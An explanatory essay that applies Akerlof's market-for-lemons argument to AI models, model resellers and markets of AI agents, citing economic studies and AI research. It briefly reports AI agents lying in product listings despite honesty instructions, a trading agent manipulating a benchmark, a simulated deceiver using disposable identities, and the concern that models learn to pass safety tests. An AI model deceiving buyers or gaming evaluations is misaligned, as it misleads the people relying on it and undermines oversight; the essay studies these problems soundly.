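# Akerlof's market for lemons and unverifiable claims about AI safety and quality

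## How hidden quality drives good products out of a market

A market for lemons is one where sellers know how good their products are but buyers cannot tell before they pay. Good products tend to disappear from such a market because nobody will pay what they are worth. The American economist George Akerlof introduced the idea in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). He chose used cars because they are easy to picture, not because the example was realistic. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), describes his article as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the argument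 to AI models, because people who pay to use a model have little means of checking how safe or reliable it is.

### One price for good and bad

Someone who buys a new car knows only the odds that it is a good one rather than a lemon. After some months of driving, the owner has a much better idea. If the owner then decides to sell, the owner knows something relevant that the buyer does not, which is called an information asymmetry. A stranger looking at two used cars cannot tell the good one from the lemon, so both have to sell at the same price.

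The shared price of good and bad used cars must be lower than the price of a new car. Otherwise every owner of a lemon could sell it, buy a new car with the money and have another chance of getting a good one. The owner of a good used car therefore cannot sell it for what it is worth, or even for what an untried new car is worth on average. Many such owners keep their cars, and most of the used cars for sale are lemons. Akerlof used this to explain why a car loses so much value on leaving the showroom, which people casually attributed to the pleasure of owning something new.

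Economists call the process adverse selection. A single price attracts poor products and repels good ones, so the quality of what is on offer falls. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' version with two grades of product, the good ones leave the market if their owners value them more than buyers value the average product on sale. Suppose buyers would pay $1,000 for a known lemon and $3,000 for a known good car, and owners of good cars want at least $2,500. If half the cars are lemons, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $2,000, so owners of good cars won't sell. If only a fifth are lemons, the buyer will pay up to $2,600, and good cars still sell.

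The outcome can be worse when cars come in many grades of quality. The best cars leave the market first, which lowers the average quality of those left. Buyers then offer less, and the next best cars leave too. This can continue until the market collapses, with only the worst products, or none, still on sale.

The buyer can also be the party with better information. Akerlof's example was medical insurance for Americans over 65, who know more about their own health than an insurer does. An insurer cannot raise the premium to match the risk, because each rise drives away healthier applicants and leaves a sicker group behind. Akerlof cited a 1956 survey in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. These figures fit his argument, but they also fit other explanations.

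### Akerlof's numbers

The model has N cars, all owned by one group of people. Car quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the average is 1. An owner values a car of quality x at x, while a buyer values it at 1.5x. If everyone could see quality, every car would therefore be sold.

When buyers can't see quality and the price is 1, owners whose cars are worth more than 1 to them keep those cars. The other half of the cars go on sale, with qualities from 0 to 1 and an average of 0.5. A buyer who works this out values such a car at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it.

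A lower price does not help, because it drives out more of the better cars. At any price p up to 2, the cars on offer have qualities from 0 to p. Their average is p/2, and buyers value that average at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, always a quarter less than the price. Above 2 every car is on offer, but the average car is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nothing sells at any price. Akerlof solved for this result directly. One can also watch it happen by starting at 2 and letting the price drop each time to what buyers would pay:

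| Price | Share of cars on offer | Average quality | Value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.13 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.63 |

With equal information, and buyers who have enough income to pay, all N cars move to people who value them more. The sale of a car of quality x creates a gain of 0.5x, which averages half a unit per car and totals N/2 for the market. When quality is hidden, this whole gain is lost. Akerlof treated the same figure as a measure of the harm dishonesty does, because people who pass off bad goods as good ones both harm the buyers they cheat and prevent honest business.

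The collapse in Akerlof's example depends heavily on two assumptions: buyers value cars at 1.5 times what owners do, and some cars are worth nothing. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, the average car on offer would be worth more to them than its price, and trade would survive. Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*, derive this threshold of two for markets with no minimum quality. They also show that where there is a minimum above zero, quality stays above it as long as buyers will pay anything more than the average quality on offer. If quality in Akerlof's example ran evenly from 0.5 to 2 and buyers still valued cars at 1.5 times what owners do, the price would settle at 1.5 and two thirds of the cars would sell. The best third would still drop out, so there would be adverse selection, but the market would not collapse.

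### When neither side knows

Akerlof ended his model by noting that if owners and buyers share the same estimates of each car's quality, however rough, trade goes on just as it would if everyone had full knowledge. Summaries of the paper often leave this out.

Uncertainty about quality damages the market only when one side knows more than the other. Suppose nobody, including the owner, knows anything about a particular car except that its quality lies somewhere between 0 and 2. Each car then has an expected quality of 1. Owners will sell for anything above 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5, so every car sells at a price in between. Some buyers end up with lemons, but the owners of good cars still sell because they don't know their cars are good. The gain from trade is again N/2.

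Something close to this may have existed in the American used-car market. *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market* (Lacko 1986), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study, used a national telephone survey from 1979–80 to compare cars bought from strangers through newspaper advertisements with cars bought from friends and relatives. Friends have more reason to be honest than strangers, so if sellers know about hidden faults, the strangers' cars should be worse. Among cars up to seven years old, the strangers' cars were no worse on any of three measures of quality, and Lacko concluded that the sellers were about as uncertain as the buyers. Among cars eight to fifteen years old, 62 per cent of those bought through advertisements had needed repairs since the purchase, against 37 per cent of those bought from friends and relatives, and average repair spending was $265 against $80.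 The older group was small (58 cars from advertisements and 115 from friends and relatives), but the differences were statistically significant.

Anyone who calls a market a lemons market has to show that sellers know more than buyers, not just that buyers know little.

### Hidden effort, and quality that never shows

In Akerlof's model, each car's quality is fixed before the market opens, and the owner decides only whether to sell. In real markets, sellers can often change the quality too. Moral hazard is a seller's incentive to cut effort or quality where the buyer cannot observe it. For example, a builder who has already signed the contract might use thinner insulation behind the plaster. Adverse selection, by contrast, concerns which sellers enter the market. A test that identifies competent builders can reduce adverse selection, but it does not stop those builders from skimping once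 they have the job.

Adverse selection is hard to distinguish from moral hazard in data. If drivers with generous insurance have more accidents, risky drivers may have chosen generous policies, or the policies may have made ordinary drivers careless. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives this difficulty as one reason tests for the effects of asymmetric information have had ambiguous results.

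It also matters when the buyer learns a product's quality. A shopper can judge the colour of a coat before paying, the taste of canned soup at the first meal, and the reliability of a car after some months of driving, which is how the owners in Akerlof's paper learn what they have. For some products, the buyer often cannot judge quality even after use. Economists call these credence goods, after the "credence" qualities that Michael Darby and Edi Karni wrote about in 1973. Repairs are the standard example, because a driver whose car runs well after a visit to the garage still does not know whether the old part needed replacing. Buyers who discover a lemon can complain, shop elsewhere and warn their friends, but a buyer of a credence good may never discover the problem, so the threat of losing customers restrains the seller much less.

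### Guarantees, brands, chains and licences

Akerlof thought that many familiar institutions exist to keep hidden quality from destroying trade. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a firm that disappoints them by no longer buying from it, and firms often put an old brand on a new product to vouch for it. Chains work in much the same way. Akerlof pointed out that American chain restaurants cluster along highways, where most customers are passing through. The chain's hamburger is better than the local average, but residents know the area and can usually find somewhere they like more. Licensing for doctors, lawyers and barbers is a form of certification, in which a third party examines a product or person and reports on the quality. Akerlof thought school diplomas, doctorates and even the Nobel Prize, "to some degree", also serve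 this purpose.

Akerlof also gave a warning that gets less attention than his list of institutions. These institutions are large because one brand or licensing body has to vouch for many sales, and so "concentrations of power - with ill consequences of their own - can develop". His examples came from India, where he had spent time at the Indian Statistical Institute. Investors there trusted new ventures if an established merchant house, called a managing agency, backed them. By one survey, these agencies controlled about two thirds of the net worth of India's public limited companies, and Akerlof argued that a scarce reputation for honesty let a firm collect a monopoly profit. Village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent, while the best rates at big city banks were 6 to 10 per cent. A moneylender knew who would repay, so an outsider who tried to undercut him would attract the borrowers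 he had turned away.

### What happened in real markets

Geoffrey Heal objected in 1976 that sellers with a reputation to protect would not cheat. Akerlof replied that institutions based on reputation would arise but would not restore the results of a perfectly competitive market. In 1982, Eric Bond published an empirical test using data on used pickup trucks.

Bond reasoned that if owners hold on to good trucks, trucks bought used should be worse than trucks still with their first owner. He compared how often the two groups had needed major engine repairs, allowing for age and mileage, and found no significant difference, which he attributed to reputation and other market forces. Lacko points out that Bond's test would give the same result if sellers knew no more than buyers. The economists Michael Pratt and George Hoffer redid the comparison in 1984 with a broader measure of repairs and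 found that recently traded trucks were worse, but they did not allow for age and mileage. When Bond repeated their test by age group, he found a difference only in trucks more than ten years old.

Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, looked at prices instead of repairs, using an auction where dealers sell cars to one another. Each car spends about a minute and a half at the block, and bidders can look at the running engine but cannot drive the car. Some sellers are new-car dealers, who take old cars in part exchange, have little use for them and send many to auction, good and bad together. Dealers who sell only used cars can keep good ones to sell on their own lots, so the cars they send to auction are more suspect. If bidders think this way, they should pay more for the same car when a new-car dealer is selling it.

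A postal survey answered by 83 dealers confirmed the difference in habits. New-car dealers sold 55 per cent of their 1984-model trade-ins wholesale, and used-car dealers sold 28 per cent. Genesove then recorded the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989. Across all model years, the new-car dealers' premium was 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. On 1984 cars it was 17 per cent, or about $400, but it fell to 14 per cent after a fuller adjustment for whether the car had had only one previous owner. The survey also pointed to a premium on 1985 cars, but he found no statistically significant one. For the two years together, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in nine. Genesove called his evidence weak, which seems right because the 1984 premium rests on fewer than 30 cars from new-car dealers.

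*The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002), a Swiss study, supports Akerlof somewhat more clearly. It uses data from compulsory safety inspections in Basel, which cover cars whether or not they are for sale. Privately sold cars were 27 per cent more likely to have a defect than comparable cars in for a routine check. Cars sold by dealers were 10 per cent less likely to have one, probably because dealers fix faults before the inspection. These results fit both parts of Akerlof's paper, the lemons and the institutions that counteract them, although only 165 of the 5,333 inspections involved private sales.

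The largest body of data comes from Denmark, where Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?*, used nearly two decades of official records covering every car and household. They estimate that an owner who sells within the first year loses about 12 per cent of the purchase price because buyers cannot rule out a lemon, on top of ordinary depreciation of 19 per cent. The penalty falls to about 6 per cent after two years of ownership and is close to zero after eight or nine. This is hard to reconcile with the American studies, which found the problem mainly in old vehicles. The difference may be partly because the Danish penalty depends on how long the seller has owned the car, and a quick resale looks suspicious whatever the car's age.

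The Danish market keeps going because some people lose income and sell good cars at a discount to raise cash, and buyers know this. The penalty appears to shrink in recessions, when more owners of good cars have to sell. Akerlof's model has no such sellers, because its owners sell only when the price is at least what the car is worth to them. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* presents a different model, in which consumers choose between new and used goods and the used market never shuts down, even when the information gap is severe. Hidden quality can therefore make a market collapse, but it doesn't always do so. Akerlof himself wrote only that it was "quite possible" that no goods would sell at any price.

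## Whether the argument fits AI models and their safety

AI models form a lemons market only if developers know something about quality that customers don't, and a good model costs more to make and run than customers will pay for an average one.

### What a buyer can see

A company choosing a model can compare prices, response times and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It can also try the model on its own work, but a short trial shows only common mistakes. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, a company that tries 100 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A developer whose model handles millions of requests has far more chances to notice the problem.

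The buyer also can't see how thoroughly the developer tested the model, or whether someone cut the tests short to meet a launch date. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it hard to determine whether companies had kept the commitments in these frameworks. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored only 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine developers, describes stated commitments as an unreliable proxy for what companies do.

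The blog post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024) applies Akerlof's argument directly. It treats both the quality and the safety of a model as credence goods, because customers who aren't experts often can't judge an answer even after reading it. A free trial reveals little, and the maker of a bad model can afford to offer one too. The post concludes that the makers of good and safe models will leave the market. It contains no data, and it underestimates how much customers learn about quality, since a programmer, for example, soon finds out whether code runs. The argument fits safety better, because a customer may never encounter the failure that the safeguards exist to prevent.

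### A different model behind the same name

The clearest case of hidden quality is a seller who advertises one model and runs another. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests, and they see only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could substitute a smaller or compressed model, either for every request or only for some. The provider could also recognise benchmark questions and run the advertised model only for those.

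Some unofficial resellers supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. The researchers found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services by sending set questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (46 per cent) failed to match the advertised model. The method raised a false alarm 3 per cent of the time when tried on models whose identity was known, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

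At two of the services, "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-source model, and one of those two charged the full official price. In four of the eleven mismatches, however, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised. Passing the identity test did not guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet it scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, against 84 per cent when the researchers accessed it directly through Google. They suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before it answered. They found no link between a service's price and how far its accuracy fell short, although 24 data points would reveal only a strong link.

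Zhang and colleagues call this a market-for-lemons dynamic. They have good evidence of the information gap and of sellers exploiting it, but not of honest resellers leaving. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing, and nothing in the study suggests that these were the honest ones. The findings also don't apply to developers' own services, because 15 of the 17 resellers were individuals who gave no clear identity and so had little reputation to lose.

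A customer can now check for this kind of cheating for less than five US cents. When asked to pick a random number or colour, a model tends to give some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare a reseller's answers with the official ones, with 250 requests per check. A reseller can still evade the check by spotting the test questions and passing them to the real model, and a harmless change of settings can set off a false alarm. More importantly, the test needs a trusted original for comparison, and confirming that a customer is getting the genuine model doesn't show that the model is safe.

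### When developers choose how careful to be

Suppose a careful model costs its developer 80 per customer and is worth 100 to the customer, while a careless one costs 40 and is worth 50. If customers can't tell them apart and a share q of the models are careful, they will pay up to 100q + 50(1 − q), or 50 + 50q. A careful developer covers its cost only if 50 + 50q is at least 80, so q must be at least 0.6.

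| Share of careful models | Price | Profit from care | Profit from carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 70% | 85 | 5 | 45 |
| 60% | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 75 | −5 | 35 |
| 0% | 50 | −30 | 10 |

Developers can choose how careful to be, whereas the quality of a used car is fixed. If each developer's type were fixed too, a market that started with 70 per cent careful models would stay healthy. At 70 per cent the price is 85, so a careful developer earns 5 and a careless one earns 45. The gap is 40 in every row, because carelessness saves 40 in costs and both kinds of model sell at the same price. Each developer therefore gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, and starting above the threshold of 0.6 does not keep the market healthy. The market ends in the bottom row, where each developer earns 10 instead of the 20 they would have earned if all had stayed careful.

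This is moral hazard rather than adverse selection. Quality can fall without any developer leaving the market, because the same companies sell worse products. If customers could see quality, they would pay 100 for a carefully made model and 50 for a carelessly made one, and a developer would earn 20 from the first and 10 from the second.

### An experiment with buyers

The example assumes that customers know the share of careful models and adjust what they pay. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which people were not very good at this. The researchers recruited 330 people online. Each made 30 decisions, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were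 right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents.

The pool held three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which revealed two thirds of the lemons but not the remaining third, which had tested well but would still fail in use. Another group, with nine lemons in its pool, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

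The pool with six lemons shows how much a partial label can be worth. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55 per cent of the time and earn 16.5 coins per decision. Using a good system earns 27 coins on average, and using a lemon earns 4.5. Picking at random from four good systems and six lemons therefore earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, which is 3 fewer than working alone. The accuracy score rules out four of the lemons. Picking at random from the remaining four good systems and two lemons earns 19.5 coins, which is 3 more than working alone.

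In the experiment, accuracy scores raised earnings by 36 coins per set of ten decisions when there were three lemons and by 24 when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from zero. People with the scores didn't use AI more often, but they chose better systems when they did. Full information raised earnings by 91 coins with nine lemons. Even then, participants handed only 57.7 per cent of their decisions to AI, although they could always pick a system that was right nine times in ten. Keeping the rest cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from handing over every decision.

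Participants who saw only names barely improved their estimates of the number of lemons, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They guessed too high when there were three lemons and too low when there were six or nine, so they used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. If real customers behave like this, careless developers can keep selling for longer than Akerlof's model implies, while careful ones lose business because customers are suspicious even when lemons are rare. People buying safety would probably do even worse, because they seldom get such quick feedback.

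Erlei and colleagues fixed both the price and the pool of systems. Sellers could not leave the market, lower quality or build a reputation, so the experiment tests how buyers behave, not whether good products disappear.

### What developers don't know either

In Akerlof's model, trade continues when sellers know as little about quality as buyers do, so the argument weakens if developers can't tell how safe their own models are. That seems largely true for the gravest risk, that people lose control of advanced AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to pass. Cotra, who works with the independent evaluator METR, finds the companies'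 safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove.

Yet the same essay describes a "massive information asymmetry" between AI companies and outside scientists. The two statements are compatible, because a developer may not know how dangerous its model is but still know which tests it ran, what went wrong in them and which it skipped.

That is enough for moral hazard, which doesn't require a developer to know whether its model turned out safe. In the example above, suppose careful work only makes a safe model more likely, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the model is safe. A developer that cuts corners still saves 40 and gets the same price. Developers' ignorance of which models are safe is therefore a good reason to doubt that those with safe models will leave the market, but a poor reason to doubt that all developers will spend too little on safety.

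### Harm to people outside the sale

Informed customers might not pay for safety either, if the harm falls on somebody else. Suppose everyone can see which models are careful, but 40 of the damage a careless model does falls on outsiders instead of its customer. The careless model is then worth 90 to its customer instead of 50, while the careful one is still worth 100. Customers will pay only 10 more for the careful model, which costs the developer 40 more. A developer that charges what its model is worth to the customer earns 20 from a careful model and 50 from a careless one.

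Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. This differs from the lemons problem, and better information for customers would not fix it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that AI has both problems: companies that buy it are unsure how to measure the risks to themselves, and the price leaves out the harm to others.

Legal liability could make the developer pay for the harm. If it had to pay the 40, it would earn 10 by being careless and 20 by being careful. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable practice and not only by what is common. But a court has to find out what the developer did, which the companies' secrecy makes difficult, and some accidents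 could cost more than any company can pay. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where US law caps what the industry owes after an accident, however large the damage.

### Whether care pays

A developer sells to the same customers year after year, so a reputation for care might be worth protecting. Its value depends on how quickly customers notice carelessness. Suppose the figures in the table are yearly profits, and one developer starts cutting corners while the others stay careful. It earns 60 a year instead of 20 until customers notice, and 10 a year after that. If they notice after one year, the developer has gained 40 and loses 10 in each later year, so (ignoring interest) the losses cancel the gain after four more years. If they take three years to notice, the gain is 120 and the losses take twelve years to cancel it. Reputation therefore gives developers much more reason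 to maintain qualities that show up quickly in use than safeguards against rare disasters.

Economic models predict that safe AI models will be crowded out, but nobody appears to have observed this in a real market yet. The market evidence is mixed and mostly indirect.

Some customers seem to pay more for a supplier they can trust. Developers still sell access at full price while resellers offer what looks like the same thing for less, although customers may also be paying for legal access and steadier service. Tomei and colleagues report that, to keep up sales, some AI companies have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses). These work like the guarantees in Akerlof's paper and suggest that customers care about the risks they would bear themselves.

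Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, though only a C+. In November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The share price rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). These events are hard to reconcile with a market that drives careful companies out, but shareholders are not customers, a share price can rise for many reasons, and customers may choose Claude for its abilities rather than its safety.

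Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The company was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could see the restrictions and did not want them, so this was not a lemons problem either.

The most often cited evidence for crowding-out is that developers have weakened their own safety promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that unilateral commitment in February, citing a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic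 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

These retreats show that competition puts pressure on safety, but they don't show that hidden quality is the cause. Developers in a race would feel the same pressure even if customers could see exactly how safe each model was, as long as those customers cared more about capability than safety. And Anthropic was describing a situation it expected, which the policy says "has not yet arisen".

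Later in the year the companies moved the other way. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in September and put safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". Endorsing a slower pace commits a company to little, but Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Amodei did not rely on customers to reward the November delay. When he announced it, he also called for mandatory testing of commercial models by government agencies or organisations they license.

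## Hidden quality in markets of AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have begun to hire and pay one another, so a buyer who can't judge quality may now be software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. The first is information asymmetry, which the paper defines using Akerlof's example of a used car.

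Hammond and colleagues describe three forms of this problem. Agents that share a goal may lack the time or means to tell each other everything they know. Agents with different goals may miss a deal that would suit both, because neither knows the least the other would accept and each risks asking for too much. Smarter agents would not necessarily avoid this, since the failure comes from their incentives. Agents may also deceive each other. In one experiment, a trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders.

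Some proposed remedies rely on the agents being software. An agent could reveal private information on condition that doing so won't leave it worse off, which is hard for a person to guarantee. Another agent might be able to check such a guarantee by reading the first agent's code. For agents that run on language models, this is still a research idea because nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do by inspecting it.

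Hammond and colleagues use the example of a used car to illustrate information asymmetry in general. They do not model a market in which agents differ in hidden quality and the good ones leave.

### What an agent advertises

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) models a market of AI agents whose quality is hidden. Agents find and call one another through shared protocols. Two common ones are MCP, which Anthropic introduced to connect agents to tools, and A2A, which Google introduced so that agents could delegate work. Both let a provider list its skills and explain how to call them, but neither has a field for how often a skill works. An agent's reliability, r, is the probability that its result is correct. The caller cannot see r, so an agent that is right 92 per cent of the time and one that is right 55 per cent of the time can publish the same advertisement.

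In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract hires another to summarise the clauses on who compensates whom. The summary comes back well written but wrong, with no error message. Such mistakes compound when agents pass work along a chain. If three agents are each right 85 per cent of the time and fail independently, the final answer is right 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). With five agents, it is right 44 per cent of the time. Asking a second agent to check may not help much, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

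Software often differs from its advertised description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers that offer tools through MCP and found that 775 (35 per cent) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. Many of these mismatches may come from carelessness, since developers reuse templates and repeat the same errors across a server.

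Carelessness matters to the argument because a lemons market needs sellers who know more than buyers, and careless sellers may not. In Mittal's formal model, each provider knows how reliable it is, yet Mittal also describes the typical bad agent as sincerely mistaken about its own abilities. Both can be true if the agent is mistaken but the company running it is not. For example, a company that swaps in a cheaper model knows it has done so, even if the agent does not.

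One of Mittal's results doesn't depend on this: no provider pays to become reliable if callers can't see whether it has. This is the same moral hazard that leads developers to cut corners. Mittal also derives Akerlof's outcome, in which reliable providers leave because they can earn more elsewhere.

### When a false claim stops paying

Mittal proposes a "trust layer" on top of the existing protocols, with three parts:

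- **A fuller description.** The agent states its reliability and the evidence for it, such as 91 per cent on a named benchmark, with an expiry date.
- **Screening.** The caller sets a task whose answer it already knows, or relies on a signed statement from a third party that has tested the agent.
- **Reputation.** A record of past results follows the agent, and old evidence expires when the provider changes the underlying model.

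Signals of reliability work only if a false claim costs more than it earns. Let g be what an unreliable provider gains by passing as reliable, and c the cost of keeping up the false claim. If reliable providers can prove themselves for free, the condition is c > g. If proof costs them something, that cost must also be no more than g, or they won't bother. Suppose being taken for reliable is worth 10 to either kind of provider. A test that costs a reliable provider 2 and an unreliable one 11 separates them. If the unreliable provider can pass the test at a cost of 7, it takes the test as well, and the caller can't use the result to tell the two apart.

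Reputation can raise c, the cost of lying, because a provider caught lying loses future business. Mittal estimates this loss as roughly δ/(1 − δ) × p × g, where δ is how much the provider values income one period later relative to income now, p is the chance of being caught in each period, and g is the gain from lying. If δ is 0.95 and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the loss is 1.9g, which is more than the gain. If the chance is 2 per cent, the loss is 0.38g, which is less than the gain. A provider that can return under a new name may lose almost nothing. Mittal accepts that there may be no solution at the protocol layer where identities are disposable or nobody can check the work.

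The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of real agents. In its simulation, false claims largely disappear once c exceeds g, but Mittal chose the reliabilities, and the simulation uses the same assumptions as the algebra.

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) reaches a similar result about effort. In its model, agents buy answers from AI models, can check them at a cost, and resell them. If customers never return, the agents don't check. If a customer leaves for good after a false answer, checking can be profitable, and agents check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law or medicine. But the model assumes that customers always notice a false answer, and the agent reviewing the contract in Mittal's example didn't notice one.

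### A deceiver with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested disposable identities in a simulation called "The Lemon Market". Twelve language-model sellers offered used cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 steps. A single deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers, depending on the run. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better. A car in poor condition was worth $5,000 to a buyer, and one in mint condition was worth $50,000.

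At each step a buyer saw up to five listings and could bid on one or pass. After a purchase, buyers could vote on whether the description had been accurate. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver dropped that identity and started a new one with a reputation of 0.8. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

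With three false sellers, the deceiver took less than 5 per cent of revenue. With nine, the deceiver took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on which model the buyers used. Bids fell from about ten per step to six. Karten and colleagues also tried sceptical buyers, instructed to compare each price with the claimed quality and to consider the seller's reputation. With six false sellers, these buyers cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 per cent without trading much less. The sceptical buyers roughly broke even, while ordinary buyers made heavy losses.

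*Agent Bazaar* mostly shows plain fraud. Akerlof's mechanism doesn't require lies, only that good and bad products sell at the same price. Here the deceiver lies outright, and buyers can partly tell the sellers apart by reputation. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while false ones averaged 0.4 to 0.5. Karten and colleagues report no honest sellers leaving. The fall in bids comes closest to Akerlof's mechanism, since suspicious buyers may have passed over good cars too. But when nine sellers were false, only three were honest, so there were also fewer cars worth bidding on.

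The deceiver controlled three quarters of the sellers but took at most about a sixth of the revenue. It did not take over the market even when replacement identities were cheap, although each setting was run only three times.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) has a theory closer to Akerlof's. Its sellers can back a claim of high quality with a warrant, which is money they stake in case the buyer challenges the product. If buyers choose sensibly, the theory predicts a lemons market without warrants and honest selling with them. In one calculation, a seller earns 16 per round from good products with warrants and 9 in the lemons outcome. The advantage shrinks if the staked money comes out of the budget for making the goods. If demand is so strong that everything sells, sellers gain nothing from offering warrants, and the theory predicts they will all deceive buyers.

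### Ratings that cost less than a cent

Agents may lie even when nobody intends fraud. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings and competed for sales. Under this pressure, they invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, despite an instruction to be honest.

The simulated platform can't check the features and has only complaints to go on, some of which are mistaken. Penalising every complaint would punish honest sellers too, so Yang and colleagues ignore complaints up to slightly more than the rate an honest seller would receive. Above that level, they penalise well-regarded sellers more heavily, because buyers trust those sellers and complain less often about the same lie. In their settings, the penalty for excess complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for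 a seller with none.

This protects buyers even if the lying continues, because low-rated sellers lose sales. The agents also lied much less when each drop in their score triggered a note asking them to reconsider what might have caused it. Merely stating the reputation rule in their instructions did not have the same effect. In a real market, though, the seller controls its agent's instructions, and a seller who profits from lying has little reason to include the note.

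ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on blockchains, where anyone can list an AI agent and almost anyone can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to mid-May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

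About 99 per cent of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and use that instead. One extra top rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. A rating cost about 0.3 US cents on Base, the cheapest blockchain, and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, the most expensive.

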